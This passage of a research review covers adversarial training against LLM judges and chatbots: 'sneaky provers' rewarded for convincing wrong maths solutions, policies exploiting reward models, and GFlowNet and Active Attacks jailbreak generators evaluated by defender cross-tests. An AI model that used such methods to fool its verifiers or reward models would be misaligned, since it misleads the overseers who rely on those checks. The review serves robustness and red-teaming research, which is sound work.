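That result could mean that few weaknesses remained, or that weaknesses remained but this kind of attacker could no longer find them. The method is also known to miss bad answers that both reward models overrate. Ordinary policies trained on the repaired reward models provide better evidence that the repair worked. They are a partly independent test because they had not learned from the attacker's reward formula, and they stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model.

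To repair their judge, Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, labelled them all wrong, and trained two new judges on these plus 160,000 existing examples. Across five benchmarks, the smaller new judge accepted ten kinds of empty answer an average of 0.1 per cent of the time. None of the ten were among the added examples. However, a judge that other researchers had trained on the original 160,000 examples alone already averaged 1.1 per cent, so most of the improvement over an ordinary chatbot did not come from the added answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report no new reinforcement-learning run against either repaired judge. This is a serious gap, because the verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* had also looked better on fixed tests.

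Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one type of fake answer, and the policy exploited another type in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the type the policy had originally settled on, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, the rule blocked the type that the judge accepted most often, and the policy settled on the same type as before. The rule left the judge's other weaknesses in place, so these results don't show that broader retraining would fail in the same way.

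Blocking known exploits can also uncover new ones. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) tested this on the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice-hockey video game NHL 26, with goals as the reward. Repeated runs of ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two scoring strategies, one for each of two types of shot, so training several attackers with the same reward would have added little variety. When the researchers stopped rewarding strategies they had already found, later runs found eight more. A new strategy was easy to define in the game, as a different type of shot or one taken at least two metres from those already found. Bad answers are harder to sort by the weakness they exploit.

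## Sneaky provers trained to fool a mathematics verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained an attacker, which they called a sneaky prover. It was a language model rewarded for wrong solutions to mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, scored highly. The problems had known answers, so a program could check whether a solution ended in the wrong number, even if nobody knew why the verifier had accepted it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions and trained another sneaky prover against it.

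The OpenAI team wanted language models to write solutions that people can check. When they trained a model only to reach the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately than solutions the model had written before training. The researchers therefore used a small verifier in place of people, hoping that solutions it could check would also be easy for people to check.

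Kirchner and colleagues adapted the method from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), in which a prover tries to make a verifier answer "yes" to a yes-or-no problem, whether or not "yes" is right. They instead gave their prover two roles. It earns reward for correct and convincing solutions in the helpful role, and for wrong but convincing ones in the sneaky role.

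Ideally, the verifier would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong solution that any comparable prover could write. But the only wrong solutions it sees in training are the ones provers have actually written, so their variety matters here too.

### One round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in pretraining. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school word problems and divided the total in half, so that the two models never trained on the same problem. A round then had four steps:

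1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In round 0, these all come from the starting prover. In later rounds, they come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each.
2. They reset the verifier to its initial parameters and train it to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
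3. They reset the prover to its initial parameters. For each problem in its half, they assign it one of the two roles at random through its prompt. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. The verifier scores each solution, a program checks the final answer, and reinforcement learning updates the prover. In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

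Only the collection of solutions passes from one round to the next, whereas in the co-training experiments each attacker kept the habits it had learned. A new sneaky prover therefore starts without the exploit its predecessor used most. If it settles on a different one, this is probably because the verifier has changed, although chance could also play a part.

The verifier also starts from scratch, so it can learn to resist old exploits only from the old solutions in its training data. The researchers kept the number of solutions per problem constant, so each earlier round supplies a smaller share of them as rounds accumulate.

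### Two rewards for the same roles

The researchers tried two rewards that depend on the role. In both, V(x, z) is the verifier's score for solution z to problem x. The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward uses V′, which is V minus the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role:

R_SRC = c · h · V′(x, z) if V′(x, z) > 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, while h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. An above-average solution earns V′ if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and loses V′ otherwise. A solution that isn't above average gets −1 regardless of its correctness or role.

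The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward checks the role first:

R_CGC = V(x, z) if the solution's correctness suits the role, and −2 otherwise

The researchers chose −2 because it was lower than practically any score the verifier gave. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to a problem, with an average score of zero:

| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
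| Wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Correct | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Both rewards favour the wrong solution that scores 1.5. But SRC ranks the fairly convincing correct solution above the unconvincing wrong one, and CGC does the reverse. The sneaky prover therefore has to stay convincing while it learns to be wrong under SRC, whereas under CGC it can learn to be wrong first and convincing later.

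SRC departs from the theory behind the game, which requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues used SRC for their main results because it worked better in practice.

### Style as a shortcut for the verifier

If the verifier improves from round to round, each new sneaky prover should need more training to fool it. The number of training steps rose this way under SRC, but under CGC it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing, as expected from the reward.

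Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under CGC the two roles soon settled into different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. If 95 per cent of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and 95 per cent of the helpful prover's were correct, a verifier that recognised only which role had written a solution would be right 95 per cent of the time. But it would fail as soon as the next sneaky prover wrote in another style.

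To look for such differences, the researchers trained a very small classifier, called a discriminator, to tell whether each solution was written in the helpful or the sneaky role. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored each discriminator by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a random sneaky solution as more likely to be sneaky than a random helpful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

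By the end of the first round of SRC training, the AUC was close to 1. In the last round, it stayed close to 0.5. Under CGC, the two roles remained easy to separate throughout training.

This pattern fits the hypothesis, but the paper doesn't test whether CGC works once the difference in style is removed. The comparison also favoured SRC, because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for SRC and reused it for CGC. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped.

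The result for the last SRC round may also have a simpler explanation. The sneaky prover took longer to start giving wrong answers in later rounds, so for much of the last round it may still have been writing mostly correct solutions, which would resemble the helpful prover's. Training a discriminator only on the sneaky role's wrong solutions and the helpful role's correct ones would help test this explanation.

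The AUC doesn't measure variety within a role either. A sneaky prover with ten styles would be easy to identify if the helpful prover used none of them, while one whose only exploit was the same small slip in an otherwise ordinary solution would be hard to identify. High separation under CGC therefore suggests that the roles had diverged, but is only indirect evidence that either had collapsed.

### New sneaky provers against each verifier

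One model played both roles during training, so interference between the roles might have slowed the sneaky prover down. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only in the sneaky role and tested them against verifiers from five rounds. They used SRC, CGC and a score-only reward, V(x, z).

The researchers counted an SRC or CGC attacker as successful once 95 per cent of its solutions were wrong and the wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A score-only attacker has no direct incentive to be wrong, so they counted it as successful once its accuracy fell below 20 per cent, when it was clearly raising its score in some way other than solving the problems.

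All three kinds of attacker generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, but the results depended on the verifier's size:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result of SRC training |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | New SRC and score-only attackers still found exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
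| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover the same size as the verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause in either case.

In these tests, an "exploit" means that the attacker's results crossed a threshold. One reliable trick would be enough, however many others would also have worked. The 8,000 steps without success could mean that the verifier had few weaknesses left, or that the remaining ones were too rare in the attackers' output for training to reinforce, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with other judges. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete and note that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

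The researchers also tested the verifier on mistakes made by the helpful prover, which was trained to solve problems correctly. In each round, they mixed equal numbers of that prover's correct and wrong solutions and checked whether the verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. It did so more often in later rounds. The helpful prover also changed between rounds, so some of the gain may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

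### Provers rewarded only for the verifier's score

Kirchner and colleagues also repeated the whole training procedure with the score-only reward and without assigning the prover roles. This resembles ordinary training against a reward model, except that they retrained the verifier after each round. They stopped a round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent, then added equal numbers of its correct and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data.

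Later verifiers generally withstood more optimisation before the prover's accuracy collapsed. Verifiers between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's size benefited most, while the smallest ones and the one as large as the prover benefited less. But when the researchers attacked two sizes of hardened verifier with SRC and CGC provers, robustness had improved only in some cases.

The protection therefore didn't carry over reliably from one kind of attacker to another. A score-only prover is trained only to get a high score and makes mistakes as a by-product, whereas a sneaky prover has to get a high score with a wrong answer, so the two may find different weaknesses. The unreliable protection is some evidence that the score-only provers missed some weaknesses, but not that they had collapsed onto a few exploits, because an attacker can use varied exploits and still miss what another attacker finds.

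Training with SRC generalized better, producing verifiers that became harder for all three kinds of attacker to exploit. The two procedures also differed in their stopping rules and mixture of solutions, so the reward may not fully explain the difference.

### Errors that became subtler

Kirchner and colleagues do not count distinct exploits or report how varied the sneaky solutions were. But their account of how the errors changed is a reason to doubt that every sneaky prover settled on the same exploits.

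In early rounds, the wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. Later ones were mostly sound, with a more localised flaw. GPT-4 rated the validity of short portions of each solution. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low, meaning that more of the text was valid but the solutions still contained a detectable error.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows two wrong solutions to the same problem about three people's ages. The round 1 solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The round 3 solution multiplies correctly but uses the wrong relationship between two of the people. A verifier could learn to catch the first kind of error without learning anything about the second.

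The summary also claims that an old exploit no longer convinces the next verifier, so the prover is "forced to explore different strategies in every round". This is plausible, but it goes beyond the reported evidence. There are few samples, and some are less subtle than the general trend suggests. For example, one high-scoring solution from late in round 3 counts 14 days between 1 November and 28 February.

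The evidence from human judges is weaker still. Ten contractors were less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, as expected if the errors were harder to spot. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

The errors changed between rounds, which is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always lead the attacker to the same exploit. But the attacker could still have collapsed onto one exploit within each round. Five sneaky provers that each relied on a single exploit would give the verifier five exploits to learn from, much as blocking known strategies produced new ones in the ice-hockey game. Subtler errors also aren't necessarily more varied, since a prover could make the same subtle error in every solution.

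### Sorting wrong solutions by type

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, sorted sneaky solutions by type, but only into broad groups. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write wrong solutions under three conditions. In the first, it had no opponent and earned reward mainly for being wrong. In the second, it also had to score highly with a fixed reward model. In the third, it had to fool a diagnosing role that was learning to find its errors.

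The researchers looked for two kinds of easily corrected error. In a "result shift", the reasoning is correct but the final answer is different. In "explicit contamination", the reasoning contains an obvious mistake or a hint that something is wrong.

When the model was trained against the fixed reward model, 94.6 per cent of its solutions showed explicit contamination. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which tended to favour answers that admitted a mistake or started correctly and then went wrong. Nearly half the solutions from the model trained with no opponent had at least one of the two kinds of error, while 92.6 per cent of those from the model trained against the learning diagnoser had neither. Other language models failed to correct an average of 56 per cent of the errors made by the model trained against the diagnoser, compared with 39 per cent for the fixed reward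 model and 27 per cent for no opponent.

We would expect a figure like 94.6 per cent if a prover had collapsed onto an exploit of a fixed judge. But explicit contamination is a broad category that could cover several weaknesses, and we can't tell how much training changed the mix without a figure for the untrained model. The test set also had only 94 problems. The solutions written against the diagnoser are even harder to interpret, because the "neither" category could contain dozens of different subtle errors or one error repeated throughout.

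Zou and colleagues use the fixed reward model to represent Kirchner and colleagues' approach, and they describe the errors from that approach as often template-based. Their comparison is not a fair test of that description, because Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier after every round, which should make a repeated template stop working.

A finer count needs a rule for deciding when two solutions are really different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) has one for correct solutions, using tasks with several correct solutions where a program can identify which one the model gave. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers substantially reduced the diversity of correct solutions at three model sizes. The models were not attackers, but a similar experiment could group wrong solutions by their first false step, although this grouping would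 be harder to automate.

### Later prover–verifier games

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, kept the restarts and the mixture of earlier rounds but used much smaller, openly available models. A fixed model solved the problem, and a second model, the translator, rewrote the solution so that a verifier could check it. In its sneaky role, the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

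Kim and Lee's reward combines features of SRC and CGC. A sneaky solution gets −2 if its answer is correct or its score is no better than average, so it earns a positive reward only if it is wrong and more convincing than average. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1. This agrees with Kirchner and colleagues' main result, but Kim and Lee ran only two rounds. They did not measure the variety of the wrong solutions.

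Another way to get variety is to require it. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a sneaky generator to alter one step of a correct solution. The generator first selects one of five predefined error types, then writes the wrong step. The altered step counts as a real error only if another model, which solved the problem from the original step at least 75 per cent of the time, never solves it from the altered one. The generator wins if the error is real and a critic misses it.

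The list gives the generator five types of error to start from, but does not require it to use them equally. Reinforcement learning could still favour whichever type fools the critic most often. The generator is also less likely to produce errors outside these types, even if they might work well.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) prescribes the attacker's strategy instead of training it to deceive. Its provers were instructed to defend a wrong answer to difficult science questions over several rounds of discussion. A smaller model accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs when the prover only argued for it, and in 18 of 198 when the prover also had instructions to keep its defence convincing and knew that the verifier was smaller. The paper cautions that these rates apply to the two specified strategies, not to every prover that might adapt to the verifier. A trained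 prover might do considerably better, because training would reinforce the arguments that succeeded.

### Errors that the generator did not supply

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to fool a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution instead of the whole. The generator rewrites correct steps. It earns +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The two models take turns training, and the reward model also trains on errors from earlier versions of the generator so that it doesn't forget them.

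On one problem about rolling dice, the generator's errors changed during training. After 500 steps it miscounted the odd numbers on the die, after 1,000 it misread a rule in the problem, and after 3,000 it took a plain average where a weighted one was needed. Like Kirchner and colleagues' examples, this shows a progression on a single problem but doesn't show how varied the errors were at any one time.

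Juneja and colleagues argue that their KL penalty and entropy bonus prevent collapse, because the optimal policy then gives every possible output a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because some of those probabilities can be tiny. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and two errors start out equally likely, an error that always fools the target becomes about 22,000 times as likely under the optimal policy as one that never does. The second error would almost never appear in the target's training.

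They also tested removing the entropy bonus. The accuracy of the model that their target guides through problems fell from 85.2 to 80.9 per cent. This might be due to less variety among the errors or to less stable training. Removing a change to the optimiser, which has no direct connection with variety, reduced accuracy further, to 79.2 per cent.

After training, the target still missed one recurring kind of error, using a theorem where its conditions do not hold. In one example, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate with every term. In another, it accepted a solution that used an inequality without showing that the values were in the range where the inequality holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was poor at producing such errors.

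If they are right, the target kept a weakness because the attacker never exposed it. But they did not count how often such errors appeared in training, and the gap could have other causes. The training problems may have contained few steps that depended on a theorem's conditions, or the target may have been too small to learn the distinction. Adding examples of these errors to the target's training data would help distinguish between these explanations.

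## Defenders trained on one attacker and tested against another

A cross-test shows more directly than a diversity score whether a narrow attacker has left a defender with weaknesses. Researchers train two copies of the same chatbot, each to refuse a different attacker's prompts, and then attack each copy with the other attacker's prompts.

If a defender trained on attacker A's attacks resists attacker B, but a defender trained on B's attacks fails against A, then A's attacks probably covered weaknesses that B's missed. This inference needs two checks. First, the defender trained on B's attacks should resist B, since otherwise its training failed. Second, the two attackers should succeed about equally often against the original chatbot, because an attacker that rarely succeeds there is unlikely to beat a trained defender.

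### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker designed to avoid collapse and evaluates it with a cross-test. The attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with twice the reward of another should therefore appear twice as often, rather than replace it.

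The reward for an attack x is

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[ log c(x, y) ] ) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here c(x, y) is a classifier's probability that the target's reply y is harmful, E is the average over several replies, and π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x. The last factor favours fluent text. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, so an attack whose replies all score 0.9 should appear about 360 times as often as an equally fluent one whose replies all score 0.5. Equally fluent attacks with the same scores should appear equally often.

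For each attack, training minimises

L(x) = ( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks, so the attacker should write x with probability R(x)/Z. If it writes x more often than that, the update makes x less probable, even if x always succeeds.

In theory, the best policy under ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also gives each attack a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r/β), where r is the attack's average reward. One practical difference is that the GFlowNet loss works for any attack, including old ones, so the attacker can keep learning from a store of its earlier attacks and relearn good ones it has drifted away from.

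The proportions were hard to control. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two grammatical attacks had nearly the same harm score, but the starting model was more than 10²⁴ times as likely to write the shorter one, partly because of its length. An attacker that followed the reward exactly would almost never write the longer one.

The researchers therefore added a second stage. During GFlowNet training, they saved every attack that scored above 0.7 and was reasonably fluent, which came to 9,021 attacks for one Llama 2 chatbot. They then went back to the starting model and trained it to imitate the saved attacks, giving each equal weight, so that the finished attacker could draw on the variety found throughout training. The second stage took less than 5 per cent of the training time.

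### Attackers that collapsed or found nothing

Lee and colleagues compared this two-stage attacker with five others, all based on a small GPT-2 model. One imitated 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets, and another received five such prompts as examples. A third learned through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a fourth used the curiosity method, which rewards novelty. The fifth was the GFlowNet without the second stage.

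The main target was Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained chatbot from Google. REINFORCE succeeded 98 per cent of the time but wrote almost the same prompt every time. Its prompts worked 91 per cent of the time on one of ten other chatbots and never on the remaining nine. The two-stage attacker succeeded 85 per cent of the time on Gemma and between 23 and 77 per cent on the other ten.

None of the curiosity method's attacks worked on Gemma, and none scored above 0.2 on either Gemma or the Llama 2 chatbot. The method found effective attacks on less protected targets, but these were less varied than the two-stage attacker's. Earlier successes with novelty rewards came mostly from weaker targets, so these results don't contradict them. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar drop in success against safety-trained Llama models.

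Without the second stage, the GFlowNet succeeded only 12 per cent of the time on Gemma, so sampling in proportion to reward was not enough by itself. Even with both stages, the attacks can be repetitive. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage method to newer models. The method raised success from 8 to 79 per cent and lowered the average similarity between attacks from 0.62 to 0.54, but the researchers still considered 0.54 too high.

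### The first cross-test

Lee and colleagues took 1,024 attacks from each attacker, had Gemma write a refusal to each one, and trained a separate copy of Gemma on each set. The table shows how often two of the attackers succeeded against each copy.

| Attacks used to train the defender | Success of GFlowNet alone | Success of the two-stage attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 11.6% | 85.2% |
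| Imitation of public prompts | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| Public prompts as examples | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| Curiosity method | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| Two-stage attacker | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The REINFORCE row most clearly shows how much a narrow attacker leaves untrained. REINFORCE beat the original chatbot more often than the two-stage attacker did and supplied the same number of training examples, but those examples were nearly all the same prompt. Two-stage attacks still succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the resulting defender, compared with 85 per cent before training.

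The reverse comparison adds little because REINFORCE failed against all six defenders. Almost any refusal training seems to have blocked its one prompt.

The defender trained against the GFlowNet alone fails the first check. It let through 11.1 per cent of that attacker's own prompts, hardly fewer than the original chatbot did. Only about 118 of its 1,024 training attacks would have succeeded against the original chatbot, compared with about 870 from the two-stage attacker, so it was mostly learning to refuse prompts that the chatbot already refused. Its failure against the two-stage attacker is therefore little evidence of narrowness.

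The row for the curiosity method may be a mistake. Both of its figures and their standard deviations match those of the original chatbot to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had trained a separate defender.

### Changing the target during the search

The two-stage attacker did best in that test, but *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that it was narrow too. Against a small Qwen chatbot, all of its attacks printed in the paper were about finding out where someone lives, and all of those from the curiosity method were about weaknesses in computer networks. Both attackers had fairly high embedding distances, so the researchers also measured how evenly the attacks were spread over a classifier's 11 categories of harm.

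Their own method, Active Attacks, changes the target during the search. A GFlowNet attacker trains for 1,000 steps. The researchers then train the chatbot to refuse the successful attacks collected so far, so that known exploits earn little reward. They also reset the attacker to its starting model, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky provers, and empty its store of old attacks. They repeat this until the attackers have trained for 5,000 steps in total. Finally, they train a fresh attacker to imitate the attacks from all the rounds.

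An attacker may still narrow within a round, so the variety comes from combining several attackers. This variety increased over the first five rounds, then levelled off. In Tava's experiment, a learning defender only delayed the narrowing, but that attacker was never reset and most of its attacks kept succeeding. Yun and colleagues did not test the resets and the repairs separately, so either could account for much of the difference.

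The repairs were cheap. They added 1 hour and 18 minutes to 22 hours and 34 minutes of attacker training, or 5.76 per cent.

Yun and colleagues ran the cross-test on four chatbots, comparing Active Attacks with Lee and colleagues' two-stage attacker. Both attackers had the same number of scored attempts during training, and each supplied 1,024 attacks to train a defender. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

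| Chatbot | Two-stage attacks on the original | Active Attacks on the original | Active Attacks on the defender trained on two-stage attacks | Two-stage attacks on the defender trained on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.7% | 77.4% | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6% | 85.6% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.3% | 94.0% | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.6% | 98.0% | 31.3% | 0.26% |

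The Qwen row passes both checks. The defender trained on two-stage attacks let through only 0.2 per cent of them, so its training had worked. It still let through 31.3 per cent of the prompts from Active Attacks, and greater strength can't explain this, because Active Attacks was the less successful attacker against the original chatbot. The defender trained on Active Attacks let through almost none of the two-stage attacks. Active Attacks had apparently found weaknesses that the two-stage attacker missed. The weaknesses the two attackers found also overlapped a good deal, since training on two-stage attacks cut the success of Active Attacks by more than half.

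Yun and colleagues describe this result as a relative gain of more than 400 times, the ratio of 31.28 to 0.07. The ratio is fragile because 0.07 per cent of three sets of 1,024 attacks is about two attacks, and two more successes would have halved it.

The larger figure in each pair also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Gemma. The mean and standard deviation for Gemma imply that nearly all the successes came from one of the three runs, in which Active Attacks beat the defender almost 80 per cent of the time. In the other two, the defender trained against the supposedly narrow attacker resisted almost all of Active Attacks' attempts. The asymmetry was in the same direction for all four chatbots, but its size in any one run is hard to predict.

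### Attackers of equal strength

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, ran a cross-test with more evenly matched attackers. They attribute much of the GFlowNet's narrowing to errors in estimating Z, and avoid the estimate by comparing two attacks at a time:

L(x₁, x₂) = [ log( π(x₁) / π(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁) / R(x₂) ) ]²

Z is the same for both attacks, so it cancels. The researchers ignored pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference could be noise. They also replaced the fluency factor in the reward with a cut-off that rejects only attacks containing very improbable tokens.

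The last change may have mattered most. With the original loss, it increased the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67, and the pairwise loss then increased that number to 108. The fluency factor had kept the attacker close to what its starting model was likely to write. A KL penalty has the same effect, so it can limit the search for new outputs even as it protects against collapse onto one.

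Kwon and colleagues took 1,024 attacks from each attacker and counted the clusters of similar texts among the successful attacks. The target was again the small Qwen chatbot. In the table, PPO means ordinary proximal policy optimization.

| Attacker | Success on the original chatbot | Clusters of successful attacks | Success on the GFlowNet's defender | Success on Stable-GFlowNet's defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
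| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0% |
| PPO with curiosity rewards | 36.8% | 4 | 0.10% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.5% | 0.75% |

The curiosity rewards cut the attacker's success by more than half and added only one cluster. Unlike in Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma, the attacker here found working attacks, but it still collapsed.

The GFlowNet, Stable-GFlowNet and PPO succeeded about equally often against the original chatbot. But 22.5 per cent of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded against the defender trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, while only 0.03 per cent of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded against the defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. PPO's attacks fell into three clusters, and the GFlowNet's defender had learned to refuse almost all of them.

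Raw success rates can mislead when the attackers are less evenly matched. Kwon and colleagues also tested Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that another group had trained to work against a range of chatbots. It beat the original Qwen chatbot only 7.4 per cent of the time, but its successful attacks fell into 75 clusters. It succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time against the GFlowNet's defender, while the GFlowNet succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time against Jailbreak-R1's defender. Although its raw success rate was lower, Jailbreak-R1 kept 40 per cent of its original success, compared with 21 per cent for the GFlowNet, so each attacker had found weaknesses that the other missed.

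### Other explanations for the asymmetry

A larger training set can't explain these results. Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues used 1,024 attacks per defender, and Kwon and colleagues repeated weaker attackers' successful attacks until the numbers were similar. The sets differed in how many distinct attacks they contained, which is the difference being tested.

Active Attacks also had the advantage of pooling the work of several attackers that each started from scratch. Casper and colleagues' two runs with identical settings settled on different patterns, so pooling separate runs might add variety even if the target never changed. Comparing Active Attacks with several two-stage attackers trained separately against the original chatbot would show how much the repairs contributed, but Yun and colleagues did not make this comparison.

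A more serious possibility is that the defenders refuse too much, since a chatbot that refuses everything resists every attacker, whatever it was trained on. All three groups tested whether their defenders had kept their general abilities. Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues used six standard benchmarks and found little change, while Kwon and colleagues used one, on which accuracy fell from 60.4 to 60.2 per cent. These benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense puzzles, so a defender could answer all of them and still refuse ordinary questions about medicine, crime or personal data.

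The attacks printed in *Active Attacks* include a question about how doctors treat tetanus and a request to research Spanish laws against assault. The classifier counted the answers as harmful because they gave specialised advice. A defender trained to refuse such questions would probably refuse many harmless ones too, and this might explain some of its resistance to other attackers.

Harmless questions could also inflate the other half of the asymmetry, the 31.3 per cent. If a defender trained on two-stage attacks correctly answers a harmless question about tetanus, the classifier may still record a successful attack. Yun and colleagues don't report how many of the successful attacks were harmless questions, and no person checked the results.

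Kwon and colleagues partly addressed the problem of classifier errors by scoring attacks on the original chatbot with a second classifier. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate hardly changed, at 93.6 per cent, and the GFlowNet's was 91.4 per cent, so the attacks did not succeed only because of the first classifier's quirks. However, the researchers did not rescore the cross-test, and both classifiers may mistake the same harmless question for a dangerous one.

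A cross-test would not identify the weakness that a defender has kept, even with a perfect classifier. Most of the two-stage attacker's printed prompts about home addresses open with the same two words, and a defender might learn to refuse that opening instead of the underlying request. One of the printed prompts from Active Attacks asks for much the same information in a plain question. If it gets through, the first attacker may have missed only a different wording rather than a different exploit. Researchers could test this by rewriting the narrower attacker's prompts in many ways, training a new defender on them, and measuring how many of the other attacker's prompts still succeed.

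## Why training concentrates on a few exploits: the explanations compared

The cross-tests are good evidence that narrow attackers miss weaknesses that other attackers can find. There are four main explanations of why training narrows them. The objective may favour a concentrated attacker even when training works perfectly. The attacker may learn only from the attacks it happens to sample. Training may remove the randomness the attacker needs to find alternatives. Finally, the cause may lie in the target, either because one weakness is far easier to exploit than the rest or because the target has learned to resist everything else.

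Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results. If the objective causes the collapse, a different reward should restore variety. If sampling causes it, repeated runs should end on different exploits. If the loss of randomness causes it, preserving randomness should preserve variety. If the target causes it, different attackers should end on the same exploit.

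### The best policy under a KL penalty

The effect of the objective is easiest to see by working out which policy would score highest on it. For a single prompt, let r(x) be the average reward of attack x. The objective with a KL penalty is then

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where both sums run over all possible attacks. Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability to attack x from some other attack. Per unit of probability, the gain at x is

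r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − β

and the loss at the other attack is the same expression, calculated for that attack. At the best policy, no such move helps, so the expression must have the same value for every attack. Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs. The starting model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence.

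Z cancels when we compare two attacks:

π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂) · exp( ( r(x₁) − r(x₂) ) / β )

Late in Tava's co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and other attacks 52 per cent. If an attacker had only two exploits, with these success rates, the gap in reward would be 0.10. At β = 0.1, the exponential is then exp(0.10 / 0.1), or 2.72. If the two exploits were equally likely at the start, the better one would make up 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 per cent, of the attacks. The table gives the better exploit's share at other values of β and when it starts out 100 times rarer than the other. The last column gives the rarer exploit's share when both succeed equally often.

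| β | Equally likely at the start | Better exploit 100 times rarer at the start | Equal success, one exploit 100 times rarer at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
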